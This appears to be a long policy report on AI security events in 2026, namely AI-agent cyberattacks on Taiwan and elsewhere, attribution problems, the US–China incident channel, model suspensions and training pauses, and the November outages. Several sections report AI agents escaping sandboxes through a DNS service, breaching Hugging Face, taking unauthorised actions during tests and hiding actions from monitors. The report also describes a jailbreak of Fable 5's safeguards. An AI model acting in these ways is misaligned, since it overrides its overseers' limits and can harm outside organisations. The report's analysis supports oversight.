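Some outside researchers doubted that the campaign was very effective. They pointed out that Claude had made up data and credentials it claimed to have, and that AI-written malware was often poor. These objections concern how dangerous the operation was and have little bearing on whether China was behind it.

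Lawfare points out that Anthropic caught the group only because the attack ran on its own platform, where its staff watch for abuse. A company that hosts a model can see what its customers ask for, when they ask, and which accounts they use. Linking an account to a government takes further evidence, such as a connection to a group that investigators already know. Outsiders can't repeat that work without Anthropic's records, so they have to rely heavily on its judgement. Anthropic also competes with Chinese AI companies and has accused several of them of copying its models through distillation. That is a good reason for someone independent to check its evidence about the attack, though it doesn't make its attribution false.

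AI Risk Explorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks* raises the question of why a Chinese group would risk detection by using Claude, an American model. Perhaps Claude was better at the work than any model the group could run itself. If so, the next group has less reason to take that risk, because freely available models keep improving.

### Four days in July

The attackers who targeted Taiwan used free software. On 12 August 2026 Dream, an Israeli AI company, published research on an attack against an unnamed Asian government. The *Financial Times* identified the victim as Taiwan, citing a source familiar with the matter.

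Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* dates the operation to 1–4 July and counts 12 waves of attacks. The attackers combined two open-source agent frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw, and ran up to eight agents at once, each with its own target or technique. When an approach failed, the agents searched vulnerability databases and security publications for another, according to the newsletter AI Central. They found a flaw in how a login service checked digital signatures and used it to create a way back in.

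Starting from one government portal, the agents mapped 21 connected systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They then targeted Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Sources differ on how far the agents got at the nuclear agency. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that they scanned it for vulnerabilities, while Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, writes that the operation moved into it. A government would probably find a break-in much more alarming than a scan.

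Dream had unusually good evidence because it recovered the attackers' entire workspace, an archive of about 1,400 files, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. The attackers' internal communications were in simplified Chinese, which is used in mainland China, while Taiwan uses traditional characters. Dream's researchers thought this suggested a link to China, but the company didn't attribute the attack to a particular group. It also couldn't identify the AI model the agents ran on.

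Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack the day after Dream's report, in a statement summarised in Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). The ministry had detected the attacks in July, and a government cybersecurity institute had begun issuing alerts on 20 July, 16 days after the last wave. The ministry said it had determined the source, methods and scope of the attacks, and that they showed clear signs of coming from overseas. The statement didn't say where they came from or mention China. The Chinese government's Taiwan office did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

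It is unclear how much the ministry knew. "Source" could mean the people responsible, in which case Taiwan had identified them but didn't name them, perhaps to protect its methods or avoid a dispute. It could also mean only the foreign servers the attack came from, and attackers often use servers in countries they have no connection to.

### What agents do to the evidence

Investigators usually identify attackers from a combination of clues, none of which is conclusive. Agents can alter several of them.

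| Clue | What an attacker can do with agents | What may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | Attack around the clock, or only during another country's office hours | The times at which people approve major steps |
| Language | Write notes and messages in any language | Slips in the operators' own instructions |
| Tools | Use public frameworks, or write new malware for each target | Settings and hidden data left in files |
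| Habits | Use techniques from public databases, or imitate another group | The choice of targets and of what to steal |
| Infrastructure | Choose servers like those another group uses | Records of who rented the servers |

Disguises of this kind are old, but good ones used to take a lot of skill and money. Joe Saunders, who runs a security company, expects AI to make them more common. In IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution*, he says attackers could use AI to imitate another group's style, language or choice of infrastructure. A newsletter in Lawfare describes a hacking group that uses AI to write new families of malware faster, so it now recovers relatively quickly when a security company exposes one.

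If AI makes it easier to imitate another group, even genuine clues become weaker evidence. As an example with invented numbers, suppose investigators think there is a 60% chance that a Chinese group carried out an attack, and then find notes in simplified Chinese. If they would expect such notes 90% of the time from a Chinese group and 5% of the time from anyone else, the probability rises to 96%. If easier imitation raises the 5% to 45%, the probability rises only to 75%. A government that wants to be 90% sure before accusing anyone would accuse the group in the first case but not in the second, even if the group is guilty in both. The language of the notes could also mislead investigators when nobody intends to deceive them, because a model may have written the notes and might have switched to a language that was common in its training data.

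A model that attackers run on their own computers also leaves no records with a provider. Il Foglio cites Kimsuky, a North Korean group that installed its models locally, where outsiders can't read its instructions to them. But in September, researchers at the security company Genians still found signs of an open-source programming agent in the hidden data of PDF files that concealed the group's malware.

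Agents also create evidence that human hackers wouldn't, because they need written instructions and usually keep notes. This is presumably why Dream had so many files to read. After a series of intrusions in Mexico, conversations between the attackers and an AI agent leaked. Trend Micro, a security company, says they describe the compromise of six government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. It used operational details and technical traces in two other reports to confirm that the conversations and both reports concerned the same group. This didn't establish who the group's members were or whether a government employed them.

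Defenders can also use AI to analyse attacks. Tim Chang of the security company Thales told IT Brew that AI has helped to disguise attacks but has helped defenders examine traffic "even better". During Hugging Face's investigation in July, the leading commercial models refused to process the attack files because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a freely available Chinese model, on its own computers.

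So AI may not make attackers much harder to identify in the end, but it will probably make the first few days after an attack more confusing. The clues a victim sees immediately, such as language and tools, are the easiest for agents to fake. An AI company or the attackers' own machines may hold more reliable records, but a victim may need weeks or luck to get them.

More attacks would also leave investigators less time to trace each one, even if the attacks were no better disguised than before. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* argues that the urgent problem is that AI makes existing kinds of attack faster, cheaper and easier to carry out, and that people worry too much about it discovering new ones.

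### Kang Lee on attacks that are hard to punish

Kang Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. He works on technology and geopolitics at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation. One of his reasons is that the companies behind Chinese models don't report crimes that involve their products, whereas Anthropic reported GTG-1002. Hackers who use Chinese models can therefore escape the authorities' attention.

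Besides the attack on Taiwan, he uses two other cases from August 2026. The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks after using DeepSeek and other open-source models to do reconnaissance and develop malware. Two days later, the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind a scanning platform and a relay network that Chinese contractors had built. Their company's clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army.

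The contractors had operated since 2018. Their scanner used many computers that reported to central domains, which the Justice Department could seize. Attackers who use public agent frameworks and a downloaded model may be harder to disrupt, because seizing their servers doesn't take away the software, so they can soon start again elsewhere.

TeamT5's report supports Lee's claim that AI increases the number of attacks, but it weakens the claim that AI hides the attackers. The company recognised the groups as Chinese and state-affiliated even though they were using DeepSeek. But it could only count the groups it recognised, so its report can't show how many others went unnoticed.

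No retaliation is publicly known after either GTG-1002 or the attack on Taiwan, and this restraint doesn't seem to have depended on whether anyone could identify the attacker. Anthropic named China in the GTG-1002 case, and the best-known American response was a congressional hearing. Ten months later, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to cooperate on AI risks. Taiwan said it had determined the source of the attack on it, but accused nobody.

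A better explanation is that both were spying operations and neither is known to have broken anything. Taiwan is also used to being a target. Its National Security Bureau logged 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2025. Lee, who describes what China does to Taiwan's networks as espionage on an industrial scale, found that people he met in Taiwan mentioned such figures without much alarm. This history gives little idea of how Taiwan would respond if agents inside an energy company cut off the power.

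Unpunished attacks can raise the risk of a crisis between states even if victims nearly always respond with restraint. Baliga and colleagues' model of deterrence implies that attackers who expect to escape blame will attack more often. Suppose each serious attack has a 0.1% chance of setting off a crisis. The chance of at least one crisis would be 9.5% after a hundred independent attacks and 18% after two hundred. A government that looked only at how calmly people had responded to past attacks would miss this increase.

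An essay in Lawfare argues that AI will calm conflict between states. Its reasoning is that large organisations have more data for defensive AI to learn from, so automation should help attackers least against the best-defended targets. The attack on Taiwan is some evidence against this, since agents broke into a government that was used to being a target. The essay does allow that if ordinary attacks become harder, some attackers may gamble on a single dramatic strike, which would raise the risk of accidental escalation.

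### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The US and China have agreed to set up a direct line for AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He left chip export controls out of the proposal. The White House announced an agreement on 25 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, and China confirmed it the next day.

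*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. Each announces a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text calls AI "super intelligence" and schedules the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text refers to AI and schedules the exchange "in November 2026". China's foreign ministry didn't adopt the American wording, but *US-China AI hotline?* in Mint reports that the ministry said it respected that wording.

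Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested some that might qualify. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face breach would have fit Triolo's description if the victim had been Chinese, but probably not Chan's.

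Triolo adds that both countries would first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. The American guidance on control incidents is voluntary, so the White House might have nothing to pass on.

Since September the two sides have mostly made further promises. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected.

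Trump and Xi met on 19 November. They pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Chinese state media reported more general remarks by Xi, who called for cooperation against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. By 20 November neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or said that the channel was working.

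### When neither government knows the source

The channel would be most useful when one government knows something the other doesn't. If an American company found that its agents had broken into a Chinese ministry, Washington could tell Beijing before Chinese investigators reached their own conclusion. But OpenAI didn't link its agents to the Hugging Face breach until four days after the breach became public, so even with a perfect hotline, there would have been nothing to report before then.

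The victim could also use the channel to ask whether the other side was responsible. A denial would be very weak evidence of innocence, because a guilty government would almost certainly deny it too. Suppose Chinese officials are 70% sure that the United States is behind an intrusion. If an innocent United States would always deny it and a guilty one would deny it 95% of the time, a denial would lower their estimate only to 69%.

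Records that the victim can check would help much more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an innocent government could produce convincing records 40% of the time and a guilty one could fake them 5% of the time. Receiving such records would then lower the estimated chance of guilt from 70% to 23%. The government being asked therefore needs a way to search AI companies' logs quickly and share some of them without revealing secrets. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

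Such a search would find nothing useful if the attackers ran a downloaded model on their own computers. Even then, the two governments could tell each other what they were doing. A country that had found an unknown intruder in its military network could explain that it was disconnecting some systems as a precaution, so that the other government didn't mistake this for preparation for war. But if the other government was responsible, it would learn from the warning that the victim had found its agents, and it could start erasing the evidence.

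ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes a planned memorandum on military crisis communications, which may matter more in such a case. The people in charge of the forces would have to respond to an AI-run attack on a military network, whether or not anyone had yet established that AI was involved.

Only Washington and Beijing are parties to the agreement. If unidentified agents shut down part of Taiwan's power grid, Washington could ask Beijing about it, but Beijing might refuse to discuss it because it regards Taiwan as part of China and the attack as an internal matter. An attack by agents from a third country would also be hard to explain, since Washington and Beijing might both lack the necessary records.

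## The suspension of Fable 5 and the training pauses of 2026

Researchers lost access to some of the most capable AI models several times in 2026, although no catastrophe had happened. The US government ordered the first interruption in June. OpenAI and Anthropic imposed the others themselves, mostly after their agents had accessed the internet or other organisations' computers without permission.

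### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was available to the general public and had strong filters against dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations that would use it to defend computer systems.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order under its export control powers. The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order contained no details of the national security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models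 stayed available. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

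Anthropic also argued that this kind of jailbreak does little harm. As a safety margin, it sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so someone who gets slightly past them usually reaches nothing dangerous. It thought Amazon's method fell within this margin. Anthropic called the jailbreak too narrow to justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and warned that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

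The government has said much less in public. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing afterwards that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" and to strengthen American leadership in AI. His statement doesn't address Anthropic's technical objection. Officials may have had other evidence, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in making the flaw sound minor. But Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's own testing centre examined the new safeguards and the ones in place when the order arrived, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

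On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Selected users therefore got back the model with fewer safeguards before the public could use the one with strong filters. This suggests that officials cared at least as much about who had access as about the jailbreak.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power. The new filter blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and Opus 4.8 answers those instead. An outside researcher debugging an alignment experiment might now get help from that weaker model.

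Anthropic and several partners are also drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It rates them by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could use them in a real attack, and how easy they are to find. Amazon's method would presumably get a low score for added ability. The scale could prevent another suspension over a minor flaw, but it rates each jailbreak separately. An attacker with ten narrow jailbreaks might be able to combine them into an attack that none would allow alone.

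### OpenAI and the Chinese developers

The order applied only to Anthropic's two models. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, although Anthropic said it could find the same vulnerabilities. The order still gave OpenAI a reason to consult the government before its next major release, because officials had shown that they could cut off foreign users' access to a new model within days of launch. In August OpenAI told the administration that it planned to delay its Astra model. A White House official described this as voluntary, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI might have delayed Astra even without the Fable order, because its own tests had just raised serious concerns about the model.

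The suspension may also have given Chinese developers time to catch up. OpenBrain's leaders in *AI 2027* make this objection to pausing, and it applies to government orders too. Epoch AI estimated that freely available models trail the best ones by three months, and users were without Fable 5 for 19 days, about a fifth of that time.

But Chinese developers gain on American ones only if American development slows, and the order restricted the use of two finished models without forbidding Anthropic to train new ones. If the order did delay Anthropic, the most likely reason is that the company's foreign employees could no longer use its best model in their work. The suspension may also have slowed Chinese companies, because it ended public access to Fable 5 after three days and so stopped them from copying the model through distillation. An American release that slipped because of the order,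 or a Chinese model that closed the gap unusually fast that summer, would be better evidence that Chinese developers gained time.

Anthropic's tests support the narrower complaint that people who defend computer systems couldn't use Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, while attackers could still use a Chinese model that could find the same vulnerabilities.

### The pauses of July and August

OpenAI's first pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided task by task what else could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour,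 on the latest models it intended to release.

On 7 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. This gave OpenAI a second reason for caution. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that Astra's delay may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing work on a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

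OpenAI says it slowed down because of the breach, the Astra finding and rapid progress in its research. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) places the two-week pause in late July, and the dates suggest that the breach alone was enough to start it. The Astra finding probably made the slowdown last longer, because OpenAI then required its strictest security for all work with Astra. OpenAI didn't restart its large reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Hacking ability would also make a misaligned Astra harder to contain.

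Alignment research could continue during much of this slowdown. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first, and Fortune (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations went on. This is close to what Carlsmith recommends, since the developer stops making its models more capable while researchers keep using the ones it has. But many tasks that used Astra had to wait, and the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

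Anthropic also paused some of its work. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other systems during security tests, which it blamed on an outside evaluator's mistake in setting up the tests. It stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and its own for a shorter time. Reuters reports that the outside evaluations had resumed by 31 August, but Gizmodo, covering the same blog post, wrote that Anthropic hadn't said when they would resume.

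Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that Anthropic suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks and tools that a model practises with. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that most reinforcement learning restarted after the company built a monitor designed not to teach models to evade it. Some environments still needed a manual review or a newer version of the monitor.

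These stops affected safety research more directly than OpenAI's two-week training pause did, because developers use cyber evaluations to learn what an unreleased model can do. Anthropic had also been moving people from other work into security since April, including about 150 product engineers. It gave security priority over research where necessary, so some research may have lost staff without any formal pause.

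### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September an OpenAI agent found another way onto the internet. It was working on an information-search task and wasn't supposed to have internet access, but it could reach a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. The agent used this service to send questions to a public chatbot.

This did much less harm than the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI's response was broader. Kahn quotes Micah Carroll, who leads some of OpenAI's safety preparations, as saying that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped". Inference means running a model after training, so the pause stopped researchers from using these models as well as the company from training them. OpenAI said it would resume training only after confirming that the gap was closed and making further attempts to break its own defences.

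The same article reports that Transluce, an independent research organisation, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that weekend. OpenAI hadn't responded to questions about it.

A few days later, reports emerged that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026), internal tests had found problems with safety, alignment and how the model handled authorisation for its tasks. Dropping the release didn't necessarily stop OpenAI's own staff from studying the model.

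### What has resumed since October

OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Counting the two-week pause in July and August, the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for about 25 of the 73 days since it discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack.

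During the September pause, OpenAI continued some AI-assisted safety work by having teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. It had left a few services connected to the outside for tasks such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes OpenAI as saying the agents found flaws "in almost every one of these services". The agents also found a serious bug in Brotli, a data compression tool used across the internet. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access and plans to do so until it considers its safeguards adequate.

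Outsiders can't yet confirm that the repairs are sufficient. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in an earlier pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this when they published their findings on 22 October.

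On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6.1 Astra had come out in October as planned, customers would have had a new top model two and a half to seven weeks sooner. In the meantime Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some programming tests, and a new Google model had passed it on a general index, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

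The table covers the main stops of 2026. "Later causes" are things that widened or prolonged a stop.

| What stopped | First cause | Later causes | Who decided | How long | Did research use stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon's report of a jailbreak | Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality | Commerce Department, then Anthropic for all other users | 12 June to 1 July; 14 days for some American users of Mythos 5 | Yes, for outside researchers and Anthropic's foreign staff |
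| OpenAI's training of models for release | Hugging Face attack | Security work on its research systems | OpenAI | Two weeks from late July | Partly; work with code or internet tools stopped at first |
| OpenAI's largest training run and much work with Astra | Hugging Face attack | Astra's possible critical cyber abilities | OpenAI | Large run until 28 August; other work varied | Partly; safety work had priority |
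| Anthropic's cyber evaluations | Claude's unauthorised access during tests | New safeguards for evaluations | Anthropic | Several weeks outside the company, less inside | Yes, for these evaluations |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments | The same incidents | Manual reviews and a new monitor | Anthropic | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | Only training in those environments |
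| OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models | An agent reached a public chatbot | More flaws found in security tests | OpenAI | 11 days, until 1 October | Yes, apart from security testing |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment and authorisation problems in internal tests | None reported | OpenAI | Permanently; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | Outsiders never got access; internal use may have continued |

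### Was one concern enough?

A single concern came first in every case. The Commerce Department acted on a possible route to misuse, and the developers acted on signs of misalignment. Only OpenAI's August slowdown clearly combined two dangers, and the second seems to have prolonged a stop that the first had already caused. No decision-maker appears to have added up several moderate risks and found the total too high.

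That is weak evidence against a limit on total risk. Companies mostly assess dangers separately, so they would seldom stop because of the total risk, even if it were too high.

The same concerns didn't always lead to a stop. The government took no action against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had found the same abilities in them. It was especially concerned about foreign access to two new and powerful models, and export controls let it act quickly. The order became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its customers were American. A company with reliable identity checks might have kept serving American citizens.

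OpenAI's changing response to its own agents is even better evidence that circumstances matter. In June, its staff let a test continue after agents had scanned the company's research network. In September, the company stopped all internal use of its most capable models because of one agent's questions to a chatbot.

Between June and September, the Hugging Face attack showed how badly such behaviour could end, OpenAI publicly promised better controls, and its models probably became more dangerous. The broader response also had a good security reason. The agent had got past network restrictions that other training runs relied on, which was evidence that those runs were unsafe too. OpenAI's own agents then found flaws that support that judgement.

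Earlier failures can therefore make later stops more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has four worrying incidents a year. If each normally has a one in four chance of stopping work, the company should expect one stop a year. If a public failure raises that chance to three in four, it should expect three stops in the following year. A plan for AI-assisted alignment research based only on the number of incidents would not account for this difference.

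Competition mostly gave companies reasons to continue, but OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra despite strong rivals. Pausing may have been easier in August because both companies had slowed some of their work, though neither is known to have made its pause depend on the other's. However, Anthropic used its announcement to renew its call for the whole industry to control the pace of development.

A suspension or pause also isn't a reliable sign of how dangerous a model is. The government's review in June concerned jailbreaks, and it ended with both models back in use. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

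## The outages of November 2026 and the limits of emergency response

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, five large American computer systems failed: Microsoft's email service, the air traffic control network, parts of JPMorgan Chase's banking system, several Apple services and a classified network at the National Security Agency. Unlike the pauses earlier in the year, nobody chose these interruptions. None was a catastrophe, and no operator has blamed an AI system, but officials linked some of the trouble to a rush of repairs that AI had helped to cause. If several emergencies happen at once, responders may not handle them all in time, and an estimate of AI risk that assumes a prompt response would then be too low.

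### From Microsoft to the NSA

The table shows the cause each operator or an official has given. The short explanations from JPMorgan, Apple and the NSA come from the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*.

| Date | What failed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Outlook email and other Microsoft 365 services, for nearly 24 hours | A hidden Windows defect, exposed by heavy traffic |
| 13 November | Radar and radio links at 17 of the 22 centres that control high-altitude flights | A new router that flooded the network with data |
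| 16 November | Some JPMorgan Chase banking services | An internal software bug |
| 17 November | Apple services including iCloud and Apple Pay | An internal update |
| 17 November | NSANet, the NSA's internal network | Scheduled maintenance, according to the NSA; patches for a newly exploitable flaw, according to the Director of National Intelligence |

Microsoft has explained its failure in the most detail. A July change to the servers that connect users to their email introduced a defect that did no visible harm for three months. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* reports that load tests missed it because they used older hardware and different traffic. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), three things then coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, an automated system had moved traffic from Teams (Microsoft's chat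 and meeting service) onto the email servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft says its servers would have coped with all three without the defect.

When some servers froze, the system sent their traffic to the others. More than 80% stopped responding in less than two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*. If total traffic stayed the same, each remaining server faced about five times its normal load. Servers that engineers restarted faced a backlog of requests and froze again.

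The air traffic failure began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m. In *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026), the FAA describes roughly 1,000 connection attempts reaching its ageing equipment every four to five seconds. The network stabilised after the contractor L3Harris disconnected two sites, including one in El Dorado, Arkansas, where it had been installing a router.

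The people involved still disagree about why the router did this. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told the Senate that L3Harris had misconfigured the device. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told the House that a technician forced the installation through without knowing that the main fibre-optic line was faulty, which set off the flood on a backup copper line (ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026)). The head of the manufacturer's parent company says the device worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it (AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*). These accounts could all be partly true, but each party has a reason to prefer its own. The Department of Transportation has asked its Inspector General to investigate L3Harris, which says it will cooperate (ABC News'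 *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026)).

In both outages, measures meant to keep the service running helped spread the problem. Microsoft's system passed the overload from server to server, and according to Bedford, the FAA's backup line carried the flood.

### How many flights airlines cancelled

Reported cancellations range from 5,000 to more than 18,000, mostly because the reports cover different periods. The tracking company FlightAware had counted 5,000 by 8 p.m. on Friday, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). Another tracker, FlightRadar24, soon counted more than 6,600, according to *Hours-long halt to US flights leaves travellers frustrated, anxious* (2026). By the next morning, a post relayed in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Over 22,000 US Flights Canceled or Delayed After FAA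 Ground Stop* (2026) put Friday's total at roughly 10,000. The 22,000 in that headline includes delays.

Airlines then cancelled more than 6,600 flights on Saturday and just over 1,300 on Sunday, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What to know about flights after the U.S. nationwide ground stop* (2026). Adding these to the 10,000 gives about 17,900, which is probably where the figure of 18,000 comes from. However, TMZ's *Massive Nationwide Ground Stop Cause Revealed After Flight Chaos* (2026) describes the 18,000 flights as "disrupted", which could include delayed flights.

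The FAA counted 12,462 cancellations, but Protos (2026) gives about 12,500 for Friday alone. The FAA figure may therefore cover only that day, in which case the three-day total would be over 20,000. The FAA also cautions that the ground stop didn't directly cause every cancellation. Before that Friday, airlines cancelled an average of 3.4% of departures, and at that rate they would have cancelled nearly 900 of Sunday's flights anyway.

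### Was it a coincidence?

Officials found no sign of a coordinated attack. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said on 17 November that he could be "fairly confident" of this and saw no sign of state-sponsored activity. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the incidents completely unrelated. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was 98% certain that the outages weren't a cyberattack.

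Some politicians and experts were sceptical. Republican senator Josh Hawley said that if it was all a coincidence, it was the greatest one in history, and Democratic senator Jack Reed called on the president to explain what was going on. Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, asked how companies that didn't know the cause could know it wasn't an attack. Herbert Lin of Stanford thought a common agent behind the failures very unlikely but couldn't rule it out. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, told the Los Angeles Times that pure coincidence was "statistically improbable" and pointed to a shared vendor, update or dependency.

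Whether it was improbable depends on how often such failures normally happen. If outages large enough for national news happened at random, twice a week on average, a week with six or more would occur about every 14 months. If they happened only once a week on average, such a week would occur about every 32 years. (Both rates are invented.) Journalists also look harder for outages once a big one has made the news. The list for that week soon included an hour of trouble with the National Weather Service's website, a problem few people would normally have heard about.

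The findings published since then mostly support the officials. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools in its final report. The FAA found no sign of an attack either, and Duffy said the agency's new AI tool for managing air traffic had played no part. Both failures involved a network overwhelmed by traffic, but their stated causes have nothing else in common. JPMorgan, Apple and the NSA have said much less, so a shared cause among those three is harder to rule out.

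### Patches in a hurry

Clayton did see one connection, saying that organisations everywhere were upgrading their systems and that some systems were "not coming back as expected". He attributed the NSA outage to patches for PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the world's websites.

PHP's security team had known about two flaws since at least 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI helped expose critical flaws in the code powering most websites* (2026). The team had several possible fixes, each with drawbacks, and the work stalled because nobody could see a practical way to exploit the flaws. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif built working attacks using both AI and their own expertise. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face breach, played a key role.

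The researchers disclosed the flaw on 21 October, and PHP's maintainers told website owners to install the patch at once or shut their sites down. Governments and companies around the world took sites offline that day, as Scribner (2026) reports in *Black October*. Britain took down 32 government services, mostly as a precaution. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, the internet company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes and millions later. The PHP Foundation said it had seen none succeed, but Amazon said attackers were exploiting the flaw widely.

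In Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, explains why companies are under pressure to install patches quickly. Large companies used to test a patch thoroughly first, because a bad patch can break a working system. They had time because attackers needed months to turn a newly published flaw into a widely available attack. Now it takes hours or days, so a company may prefer a 1% risk of breaking something to the risk of an attack costing $50 million.

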